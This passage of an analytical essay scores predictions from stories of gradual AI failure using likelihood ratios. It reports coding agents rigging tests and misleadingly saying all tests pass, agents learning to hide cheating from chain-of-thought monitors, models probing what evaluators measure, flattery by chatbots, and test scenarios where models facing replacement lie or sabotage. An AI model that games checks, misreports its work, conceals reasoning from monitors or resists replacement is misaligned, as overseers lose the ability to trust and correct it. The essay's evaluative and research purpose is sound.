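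## How to score conditional predictions fairly

Most of the stories' late predictions aren't due yet, so nobody can judge them by counting hits and misses. People have scored other old predictions about technology that way, though, and their results depended heavily on how they counted.

### Earlier scorings

In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which described life in 2009. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong split the description into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to mark them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine volunteers Armstrong recruited himself chose true or weakly true 42% of the time and false or weakly false 46% of the time. A second group, from a volunteering site called Youtopia, was harsher, choosing them 30% and 57% of the time. Kurzweil's own count was 102 right out of 108, or 127 out of 147.

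Some of that gap probably comes from deciding what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long journeys, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer scored these as two predictions, the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half credit for predicting that local roads would mostly stay the same.

Arb Research, a consultancy, accounted for easy predictions by grading difficulty as well as correctness. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned it to assess predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their fiction, which avoided selecting people already known for being right. Arb scored each prediction from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty, where 1 meant people generally knew the prediction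 already and 5 meant no trend pointed that way. Asimov and Clarke got about half their predictions right and Heinlein about 35%.

One of Heinlein's predictions looks conditional. He wrote that interplanetary travel was waiting at the reader's front door and added, "It's yours when you pay for it." Arb's grader took this as a forecast of commercial trips to other planets, which haven't happened. But Heinlein may have meant that the technology would be ready if someone was willing to fund it, and nobody has funded a crewed trip to another planet. A prediction like that doesn't fit well in a table with columns only for right, wrong and ambiguous.

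Arb's project took about eight person-weeks. Spicer, in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, tried to repeat a small part of it with a language model, using one newspaper article by Asimov. Arb had found 14 predictions in the article, and the model found 15. Spicer could match ten between the two lists, and the model gave the same grade as Arb on seven of those. On repeated runs with the same article and instructions, the model found between 12 and 17 predictions.

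Two scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo are closer in subject to the gradual-failure stories. His *What 2026 looks like* (2021) describes each year from 2022 to 2026. For *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), Spicer alone graded 35 predictions for the first three years in about an hour, mostly by intuition. Spicer judged 19 completely right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. (The printed totals are 8 and 6, but a reader pointed out that the columns add up to 9 and 7.) The completely right share fell from 7 of 9 predictions for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024.

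Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says of the same scenario, "He got it all right," and then lists some exceptions. For example, the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as it predicted. A reader who judges the scenario's overall direction can reasonably be more impressed than one who grades each sentence.

Kokotajlo's second scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025 with dates and numbers, which made it possible to compare the pace of events with the story. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the numerical predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. But the best score on a test of programming skill rose only from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, while the scenario predicted 85%.

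The 65% also depends on the averaging method. It comes from averaging within categories first, so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 numerical predictions, doesn't dominate. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, was even more generous. It put reality only about a month behind the scenario in September 2025, so authors who grade their own work aren't always the most generous graders.

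The assessment also changed during 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at one company as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Less than three months earlier, in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of that much acceleration below 4%. Any score of a prediction about AI should therefore include the date of the assessment.

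Nobody can measure Christiano's or Critch's stories this way, because they include no predicted pace to compare with reality. Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper on AI forecasts put conditional predictions in a separate category. Their example was Robin Hanson's claim that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it was easy to copy and cheap to run. The paper is better known for its finding that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this result came from a spreadsheet error, and both authors agreed with her. Such mistakes are much easier to catch when scorers publish the whole spreadsheet.

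### Why the Brier score doesn't fit

The Brier score is the usual way to grade probability forecasts. For a single forecast it is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The final score is the average over many forecasts. Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25.

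Spicer considered the Brier score inappropriate for texts like Asimov's, and it is also inappropriate for the gradual-failure stories. Christiano wrote "will likely", which one scorer might translate as 70% and another as 90%. If the event doesn't happen, his penalty is 0.49 or 0.81, depending only on the scorer. A prediction that isn't due has no outcome to put into the formula.

Christiano's forecast to Filan is an exception because it has a probability and a deadline. He gave a 5–10% chance that AI would take over most jobs within ten years. If that hasn't happened by December 2031, his forecast will score between 0.0025 and 0.01, which is excellent. But it would still be only one forecast, and a forecast of 0% would have scored even better.

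### A method for conditional claims

Likelihood ratios suit these texts better because a scorer can use a range of probabilities instead of turning an author's words into one exact figure. The coding sheet already lists each claim's condition and event. It would also need to name a rival account and give two probability ranges for the event, one assuming the story is right and one assuming the rival is.

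The scorer also has to estimate a, the probability that the condition is met. Call the story's general claim H. The probability of what people have observed, if H is true, is:

P(observation | H) = a × P(observation | condition met, H) + (1 − a) × P(observation | condition unmet, H)

The scorer works out the same sum for the rival, R, and compares the two:

evidence in bits = log₂ [P(observation | H) / P(observation | R)]

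One bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of the story, minus one bit halves them, and zero leaves them alone.

The estimate of *a* should come from evidence other than the event. If a scorer decides that AI must be running a company because it was caught stealing there, the theft counts twice. Using the same *a* for both hypotheses assumes that the story and its rival agree about how far AI has advanced. If the story predicts that the condition will be met sooner than its rival does, that prediction is a separate claim and needs its own row.

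A prediction's score can depend heavily on which rival view it is compared with. A successful fix for a bad proxy is about zero bits of evidence for Christiano's story over the view that people will keep fixing bad proxies forever, but it is substantial evidence for his story over the view that AI systems will turn on everyone at the first opportunity.

Take an invented story in which a country gradually loses control of its automated warehouses. The rival view is that the software has ordinary faults, which engineers will go on repairing. The story makes three claims:

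1. Once AI writes the stock reports, some reports will overstate the stock.
2. Once managers can't check the reports, the AI will hide losses from auditors.
3. Once AI runs nearly every warehouse, nobody will be able to replace it.

AI already writes the reports, and some have overstated the stock. This had a probability of 0.9 under the story. Under the rival, the probability was 0.6, because ordinary faults also produce bad reports. The ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, or +0.58 bits.

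For the second claim, it's unclear whether managers can still check the reports, so a is 0.5. Auditors have found no hidden losses. If managers can't check, the probability that auditors would have found some is 0.6 under the story and 0.3 under the rival. If managers can check, it is 0.05 under both. The probability of finding nothing is therefore:

- under the story, 1 − (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.675
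- under the rival, 1 − (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.825

The ratio is 0.675/0.825, or about 0.82, which is −0.29 bits.

People still run most of the warehouses, so the condition for the third claim has not been met. Until it is, the two views lead to the same predictions, so the claim adds zero to the score.

The total is about +0.30 bits, which multiplies the story's odds by 1.23. Someone who gave it a 20% chance beforehand should now give it about 23.5%.

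### How fragile the total is

Small changes to the inputs can reverse that result.

| Change to the example | Total in bits | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.30 | 1.23 |
| The rival gives bad stock reports a probability of 0.8, not 0.6 | −0.12 | 0.92 |
| The rival gives them 0.3 | +1.30 | 2.45 |
| Managers definitely can't check the reports (a = 1) | −0.22 | 0.86 |
| Managers almost certainly can (a = 0.1) | +0.54 | 1.45 |

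The most important input here is how often ordinary faults would produce bad stock reports, and that rate doesn't depend on the story's argument about losing control. It would be worth asking a warehouse engineer about the rate before debating AI any further.

Since each input has a range, the total should have one too. The ratio always moves in one direction as any single input rises, so a scorer can find the lowest and highest totals by trying only the ends of the ranges. With the ranges in the table, the total runs from −0.64 to +1.54 bits, which means the odds on the story might have fallen by about a third or nearly tripled. Printing "+0.30" alone would make the result look far more certain than it is.

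Probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 are best avoided. A story that gives an event a probability of 0 loses infinitely many bits if the event happens even once, and hardly anyone who writes "never" means it that strictly.

If the auditors had found hidden losses, the second claim would have earned the story 0.89 bits, or log₂(0.325/0.175). A supporter who would have accepted that credit has to accept the loss of 0.29 bits when the auditors find nothing. The loss is smaller than the possible gain because finding nothing was the more likely result on both views.

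The score also depends on how hard people looked. If the auditors were careless and would have found only half of the cases that the original figures assumed, finding nothing lowers the story's score by only about 0.12 bits. The observation to record is that the auditors found nothing, not that there was nothing to find.

### Why related claims can't simply be added

Adding up bits is valid only if the claims are independent once you assume either hypothesis. Predictions from the same story rarely are.

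Suppose the same AI model writes stock reports for a second warehouse, and those reports overstate the stock too. A scorer who treats this as a new claim with the same probabilities adds another 0.58 bits, for a total of 1.17. But after the first bad report, a second was likely under both the story and its rival. If its probability is now 0.95 under the story and 0.9 under the rival, it adds only about 0.08 bits, for a total of 0.66. With ten warehouses, a scorer who treated each as a new claim would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, a factor of about 58, for what may be a single fault in one model.

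A reader of Armstrong's results pointed out that someone could make a thousand predictions about computer performance at one-minute intervals, and nearly all of them would come true or fail together. Scenario writers don't do this deliberately, but the number of claims in a scenario depends on who splits up the text. The AI Futures Project averaged 15 numerical predictions from the AI 2027 scenario, while *AI 2027 Tracker: One Year of Predictions vs Reality* tracks 53.

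Part I of Christiano's 2019 story is especially prone to this problem because its claims form a chain. If AI widens the gap between measurable and hard-to-measure goals, then flattery by chatbots, cheating by coding agents and misleading sales figures may all follow. A scorer should group claims that share a cause and score the first in the usual way. For each later claim, the scorer should estimate how much more likely it is under the story than under the rival, given everything already counted in that group. If nobody can estimate that, it's safer to score only the most informative claim in the group.

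### The unfalsifiability objection

Under this scoring, a prediction that isn't due yet gets a zero, and some critics would say that this is what's wrong with such predictions. Barnett and colleagues ask that a theory about what training does to AI systems predict something about the systems developers are training now. They don't ask Yudkowsky and Soares to produce a hostile superintelligence as proof. But if all of a theory's predictions are about future superintelligence, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable".

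They compare suspicion of well-behaved AI to suspicion of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, and a poisoner would also want them to look delicious, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

Barnett and colleagues also object that evidence seems to count only in the theory's favour. An online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists six kinds of bad behaviour by AI models, including flattery and cheating on programming tasks, as what their theory predicts. But when models are friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers trained them to be, so the friendliness reveals little about the models' motives. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662 he calculated from parish records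 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six, and anyone with the same records could check his result.

This complaint is even more awkward for the gradual-failure stories, because they predict good news early on and disaster only under conditions that don't hold yet. A supporter can treat good news as the early stage and bad news as the start of the late stage. If another ten years pass without a disaster, the supporter can say the conditions still haven't been met. The people who judge whether they have been met may also be the people who believe the story. Meanwhile, a rival theory that made definite, correct predictions about today's systems gets no credit for them.

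That would be a fair description of how some people use the stories. Four rules make it harder to do.

The scorer first writes down, before the evidence comes in, what would show that a condition is met and what would then count for or against the claim. For the second claim about the warehouses, the entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | In a blind test, managers spot fewer than one in ten false stock reports |
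| Counts for the claim | Outside auditors find losses that the AI knew about and concealed |
| Counts against it | Auditors count the stock at 200 randomly chosen warehouses and find no such losses |
| Date of the next check | 31 December 2028 |

*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) is a precedent for this. It grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, and lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict. It found three predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade.

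The second rule would often forbid a verdict of "on track". A deferred claim, meaning one whose condition isn't met, gets no credit, even if events seem to be moving toward it. For example, rising wealth doesn't count as support for Christiano's story, because people also expect it on the way to a good future. If an early sign does favour the story over its rival, it should be on the score sheet as a separate claim.

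The third rule is to publish the number of deferred claims next to the score. Readers who see only "+2 bits" can't tell that the score comes from three claims, with 17 deferred. Publishing the number also lets them check whether it falls over time. If AI systems take over much more work in the next five years and all 17 claims are still deferred, readers should suspect that someone keeps changing the conditions.

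We score critics' forecasts the same way. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems are strong enough to resist control in some circumstances but not in others, much as nobody could easily shut down Microsoft but Microsoft can't take over the world. They write that during that period "we will be able to observe problems, iterate, and course-correct". This prediction is also conditional, and most of it is deferred because society can still switch today's systems off, so it gets zero bits for now.

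Evidence against their view that the most plausible risks have precedents in existing systems could come sooner. One example would be a serious accident caused by a kind of behaviour that nobody had seen in earlier models.

Forecasts of when the conditions will arrive should be scored too, whoever makes them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts by cautious and optimistic people, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers and Todd himself also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. A critic who dismisses the stories because their conditions are decades away is also forecasting when those conditions will arrive, and should be marked down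 if they arrive sooner.

### What the rules leave unanswered

Anyone who writes the triggers in December 2026 for a 2019 story already knows what has happened since. The 2021 cut-off date keeps that knowledge out of the wording of the claims but can't keep it out of the probabilities. Fischhoff's students couldn't ignore an outcome even when he asked them to. So the probability ranges need to be wider for evidence people have already seen than for evidence still to come. It also helps if someone who holds the rival view sets its probabilities, because a believer in the story will tend to set them too low for whatever has happened.

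Even when a prediction states its trigger clearly, it can be hard to tell whether an event meets it. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 nothing in ordinary use would be as extreme as the worst chatbot incidents of 2023 and 2024. A footnote limited this to behaviour that users hadn't encouraged. Then xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users typed and partly on its own. When AI Futures Project graded the prediction, it couldn't say how much this incident should count.

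There is also no agreed way to score a story on a question it doesn't address. Suppose a rival gave a 90% chance that chatbots would mostly do as people asked, and the story didn't mention chatbots. If chatbots turn out to be obedient, a scorer who assigns the story 50% will score it 0.85 bits below the rival, while one who assumes its author would also have said 90% will score the two equally. Comments from the time can sometimes settle this, as they largely do for Christiano. Where they don't, the first method penalizes an author for a view they may not have held, and the second gives a vague author as much credit as a rival who made a clear prediction.

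The method doesn't supply a starting probability either. After the warehouse evidence, someone who began at 1% should be at about 1.2%, and someone who began at 50% should be at about 55%, so they still disagree almost as much as before. The poisoned-cookie argument is mainly about this starting point. People know from long experience that colleagues who bake are almost never poisoners, but nobody has comparable experience with AI systems more capable than their overseers.

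The hardest claims to score are those that can be tested only when it's too late to act on the result. If the conditions are met in one firm or industry at a time, as Barnett and colleagues' picture of a long middle period implies, people will get some results in time. If they are met everywhere within a few months, the score sheet might become irrelevant while most of its predictions are still marked as deferred. In that case people have to judge the stories by their reasoning. When the essay by Barnett and colleagues appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected to its insistence on empirical evidence alone. The reader had a point, since a sound argument can justify precautions before there is any record to score, though it can't justify saying that the record has already confirmed the story.

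## Scores for the predictions that can be tested now

Seven claims now have enough evidence to score. Six come from the stories, and the seventh is Richard Ngo's rival prediction that AI systems will learn to follow instructions. Each gets a range of likelihood ratios, where a ratio above 1 favours the story and one below 1 favours its rival. The range runs from what a sceptical scorer could defend to what a sympathetic one could.

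The rival view to Christiano's claims about proxies is that AI systems have ordinary faults, which engineers will keep finding and fixing, and that better training will produce systems that do what people ask. The ranges are wide because scorers already know how the evidence turned out.

### Failures that people notice and fix

Christiano expected that, for a while, people would notice failing proxies and repair them. The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

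According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had begun rewarding the model for thumbs-up ratings from users. It believes that this and several other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and launched the update. Three days later the problem was clear, and on 28 April the company began restoring the previous version.

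Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones OpenAI wanted. OpenAI's published guidelines had a section against flattery. The company promised to change its training in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and later said it was adding a check for flattery to its release tests.

A successful fix barely separates Christiano's view from its rival, so it matters more whether such repairs last.

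Flattery has neither disappeared nor grown steadily worse since then. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares three generations of Google's Gemini models, whose average flattery score rose from 1.43 to 1.83 and then fell to 1.48. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. The models were flattering on average, but newer models were no more flattering than older ones.

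Cheating on programming tests has changed much more. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) examined 3,810 attempts that had earned full marks on five sets of tests. Language models judged the attempts and counted a pass as cheating only if the record contained evidence of a trick, of the agent's intent and of a link between the trick and the grade. The percentages below are the share of each model's passes on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems, that were counted as cheating.

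| Developer | Older model | Model with the most cheating | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The test set-up may partly explain the recent fall in cheating. The most common way to cheat was to look up the official solution in a project's saved history, and some models may have had easier access to that history than others. The latest models also passed fewer of the problems that allow cheating. This explains little of the change at Anthropic, because Fable 5 had cheated on 67% of the 36 problems that Fable 5.1 passed.

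Developers presumably didn't train their models against Scale AI's audit, which makes the fall somewhat better evidence of real improvement.

Repairing the tests sometimes took several tries. In one case, a patch stopped agents from reading a hidden test in the project's history. But a second copy remained elsewhere in the files, and an agent read it in one of seven later attempts. Once that copy was gone, agents no longer reached the test in new attempts, and one of them solved the problem honestly.

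Christiano predicted that patches would eventually become too hard for people to work out, but people were able to work these out. A sceptic can cite the quick repairs and the recent fall in cheating, while a sympathetic scorer can cite flattery that keeps coming back. Both views are consistent with all of this evidence, so the scores range only from 0.9 to 1.1.

### More code, but not much more software

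Christiano also claimed that AI would widen the gap between measured and real results. A mid-sized software company provided a good test in June 2025, when its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by the number of merged pull requests (accepted changes to a program) per engineer per month.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. To separate AI's effect from other changes, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by about 46%.

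Engineers mostly didn't split their work into trivial pieces to hit the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance, and developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards. At most a fifth of the gain came from working more days.

Human checking did decline. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The company's chosen measure didn't capture either decline. He and colleagues add that their checks are evidence against gaming of the measure but don't show whether the extra code was worth having.

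In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured software releases and app use as well as the amount of code written. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each with a similar developer from a year earlier. With the full range of AI tools, developers saved 180% more changes to their code, but they worked on only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases. More new apps appeared across four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them.

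That looks like Christiano's gap, but Demirer and colleagues explain it by human bottlenecks. Software needs human work such as review as well as code, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that extra code can't replace human work at all. A simplified, one-stage version of such a model, with equal weights, is:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

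The elasticity is 0.25, so the exponent is 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If code increases to 2.8 times its old level while human work stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. A gap of roughly the observed size can therefore appear without any AI system pursuing a bad measure.

Later evidence should distinguish the two explanations. If people are the bottleneck, releases should catch up as AI takes over more of the reviewing and testing. If AI is mainly getting better at producing what people measure, releases might also catch up, but with the usefulness of the software lagging behind. For now, the flat use of new apps slightly favours Christiano's explanation and the lack of gaming slightly favours the rival explanation, which gives a range of 0.9 to 1.3.

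### Persuasion and truth

Christiano contrasted persuading a voter with helping the voter work out what is true, and expected AI to widen the gap between the two. AI is good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported four experiments in which 6,923 people had text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had three weeks' notice.

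AI still shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the system that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In another of the experiments, AI had more than three times as much effect on donations to Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

The AI systems won mainly by making many more factual claims. When the researchers limited one to a debater's length and writing speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. This is close to what Christiano feared, since selecting a system for changing minds would do little to make it truthful.

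The effects faded, however. Five to ten months later, the average shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

An AI system also can't persuade people who never discuss the subject with it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to prompt such conversations, but the subject still never came up for 40% of the group. The hidden campaign moved support by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation that another group had at the end.

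Both studies measure persuasion, which is only half of Christiano's comparison. Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment is more helpful for the other half. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how to interpret new evidence, and let some of them consult a chatbot first. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for whatever people were already inclined to do than against it.

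Even so, people who had leaned toward opposite views moved closer together after using the chatbot. On questions with a correct answer, they also became more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected AI advice to drive people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users take the flattery into account and still learn something from the rest.

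Users also found a more flattering version of the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. So choosing models by what users like may not always increase flattery, although OpenAI's experience in April 2025 suggests that it does. People who want personal support may rate flattery more highly than people who have to make a decision.

None of these studies compares the two abilities directly. A better test would have one model talk to two groups for the same length of time, trying to persuade the first and inform the second. Researchers could then repeat the test with newer models to see which ability is growing faster. Until someone does that, a sceptic can stress the gains in accuracy and a sympathetic scorer can stress the power of false claims, so the score ranges from 0.8 to 1.3.

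### Cheating the grader

In Christiano's 2021 story, AI systems get results that look good by using methods they know their users would reject. Coding agents now do this often enough to cause trouble for the people who test them.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR's estimate of the model's task length is about 11.3 hours if attempts in which it cheated count as failures, and roughly ten times as long if they count as successes. The UK AI Security Institute also found cheating in its own tests, although it hadn't prompted any model to cheat. It treats its figures as a lower bound because its automatic monitor may miss some cases.

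Two experiments largely ruled out the possibility that agents cheated like this by accident, without knowing that they were breaking a rule. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade cheating, and an honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code anyway. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, and 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated themselves.

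*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) also used coding tasks that agents couldn't complete honestly. Three models cheated in 264 attempts and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27% of them. If an agent rigs a test and then reports that all tests pass, the report is literally true but will probably mislead the user.

When the agents cheat, they often say so in their written reasoning. Rogero cites a study by Thaman in which 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit justification. But developers can lose this evidence if they train against it. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised agents when a monitor found cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong training, the agents kept cheating but stopped writing down that they intended to. The penalties taught concealment, as Christiano had warned they might.

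Evidence that AI systems cover for one another, as the factory and its auditors do in Christiano's story, is much weaker. Vaid's agents copied their teammates' cheats, but that isn't collusion. When Vaid added an AI reviewer, it approved only one of 172 cheats, though this was an easy test of its honesty because it apparently had nothing to gain by approving them. Despite the rejections, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat from the reviewed work also cheated.

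Both scorers might give findings like these a 90% chance under Christiano's account, but they would disagree about the chance under the rival account. Someone who already expected capable agents to exploit bad tests might say 75%, for a ratio of 1.2. Someone struck by how often the agents knowingly broke a rule might say 36%, for a ratio of 2.5. A sceptic could also cut the lower ratio by a fifth, to about 1.0, because of the honest reviewer. The range is therefore 1.0 to 2.5, the widest of the seven.

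### Following instructions or pleasing the grader

Vaid's experiments also help distinguish Ngo's prediction from Christiano's alternative, which is that systems learn to do whatever earns a high rating. They can do this because the instructions forbid what the faulty test rewards.

A sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests made a large difference to how often they cheated. Of 68 agents who read it and worked alone, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who didn't read it, worked in teams and had an empty record. The instructions forbade cheating in both cases, so it seems many agents gave more weight to what would earn approval than to what they had been told to do.

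Vaid suggests instead that the agents took acceptance as permission. If so, they were trying to work out what people wanted and got it wrong, which is closer to Ngo's view. Some of them wrote that earlier records suggested the approach was acceptable. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Vaid's explanation can account for the fall, but not for why most agents still copied a cheat that had been rejected in an audit. They may have copied it just because the record contained code that passed.

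Several results favour Ngo more clearly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat that had been accepted in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. In another experiment, Vaid linked agents in networks of 256, each with one agent set up to cheat, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but it reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

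Claude's perfect record may depend on the task. Vaid mentions a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Models' descriptions of themselves are not a reliable guide to their behavior either. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* found only a weak relationship between how often models chose a shortcut in written dilemmas and how often they cheated on coding tasks.

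These experiments also used short programming tasks, while Ngo's prediction was about new instructions over longer periods. Much of the evidence already counted in the score for cheating, so it shouldn't count again here. Of the rest, the effect of the acceptance sentence favours Christiano, and the models and settings in which agents obeyed favour Ngo. The ratio for Christiano's view over Ngo's is 0.7 to 1.2.

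### Signs of influence-seeking

Christiano found it "very plausible" that training would produce influence-seeking systems by default. The rival view is that current systems have a mixture of bad habits but no lasting plan to gain power.

Researchers usually test for influence-seeking in invented settings. They might give a model a job at a fictional company, let it discover that its developers plan to replace it, and watch for lies, sabotage or deliberately poor work. Models sometimes misbehave in such tests.

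Critics object that the settings are artificial. A scenario that gives a model a motive, an opportunity and hardly any honest alternatives can read like fiction about a dangerous machine, and the model may just be continuing the story. It may also recognise that it is being tested.

In one of its tests for deliberately poor performance, Apollo, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the researchers were measuring. Forkast reports that the model was completely wrong in about 70% of these cases. A model that guesses wrong so often isn't yet good at deceiving its examiners. Trying to work out what a test measures would help a system with a hidden goal, but it would also help one that was only pursuing a high score.

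METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment, and that it had limited ability to reason secretly or carry out complex long-term plans. If that is right, the model couldn't have acted as a patient influence-seeker, and its good behaviour is weak evidence of what more capable models will do.

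Nobody seems to have published a clear case, from ordinary use, of a system that behaved well in order to gain influence for later. METR (2026) includes notable absences of evidence among the grounds for its findings about AI agents, and this absence should count for something too. How much it counts depends on whether current models meet Christiano's conditions and on how good the search has been:

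| | Sceptical scorer | Sympathetic scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that current models meet the conditions | 60% | 20% |
| If they do, chance of a clear case by now on Christiano's view | 40% | 10% |
| If they do, chance of a clear case by now on the rival view | 5% | 5% |
| If they don't, chance of an apparent case on either view | 2% | 2% |
| Ratio for finding no clear case | 0.78 | 0.99 |

A sympathetic scorer might also give the misbehaviour in invented settings a ratio of 1.2, while a sceptic who thinks the models were playing a role would leave it at 1. The final range is 0.8 to 1.2. Neither scorer has learned much so far, so better tests could move the range far in either direction.

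### Competition and automation

Critch claimed that competition would push firms to automate no matter who ran them. The rival explanation is that firms adopt AI because it is useful, and would do so even without much competition.

Adoption has been fast. He and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 70% of developers said they used AI every day in 2026. The online retail company Shopify set a basic expectation that every employee use AI effectively, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase fired engineers who didn't adopt it.

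Automating one job can also create pressure to automate the next. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. AI reviewed about 19% of pull requests before the change and 84% by the end. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also suggest that a growing pile of pull requests led developers to try AI for reviewing.

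*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Human review tended to decline as signs of automation increased. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, another person reviewed fewer than 30% of pull requests, compared with roughly 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI. But the difference between ordinary AI-assisted pull requests and the rest disappeared when each contributor was weighted equally, so a few very productive people may account for it.

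At the company in He and colleagues' study, the order to double output had little effect on its own. Output rose mostly as individual developers began using the tools and then used them more. That fits Critch's idea that the outcome doesn't depend much on who gives the orders, but it is also what you would expect if the tools were useful.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally is more direct evidence about competition. A unilateral pause is one that a company makes whether or not its rivals stop too, so it is the kind of promise Critch would expect competition to break. But a company can also drop a promise for other reasons, such as its managers no longer thinking a pause would help. The evidence would be stronger if several companies with very different leaders made the same promise and each dropped it when a rival pulled ahead.

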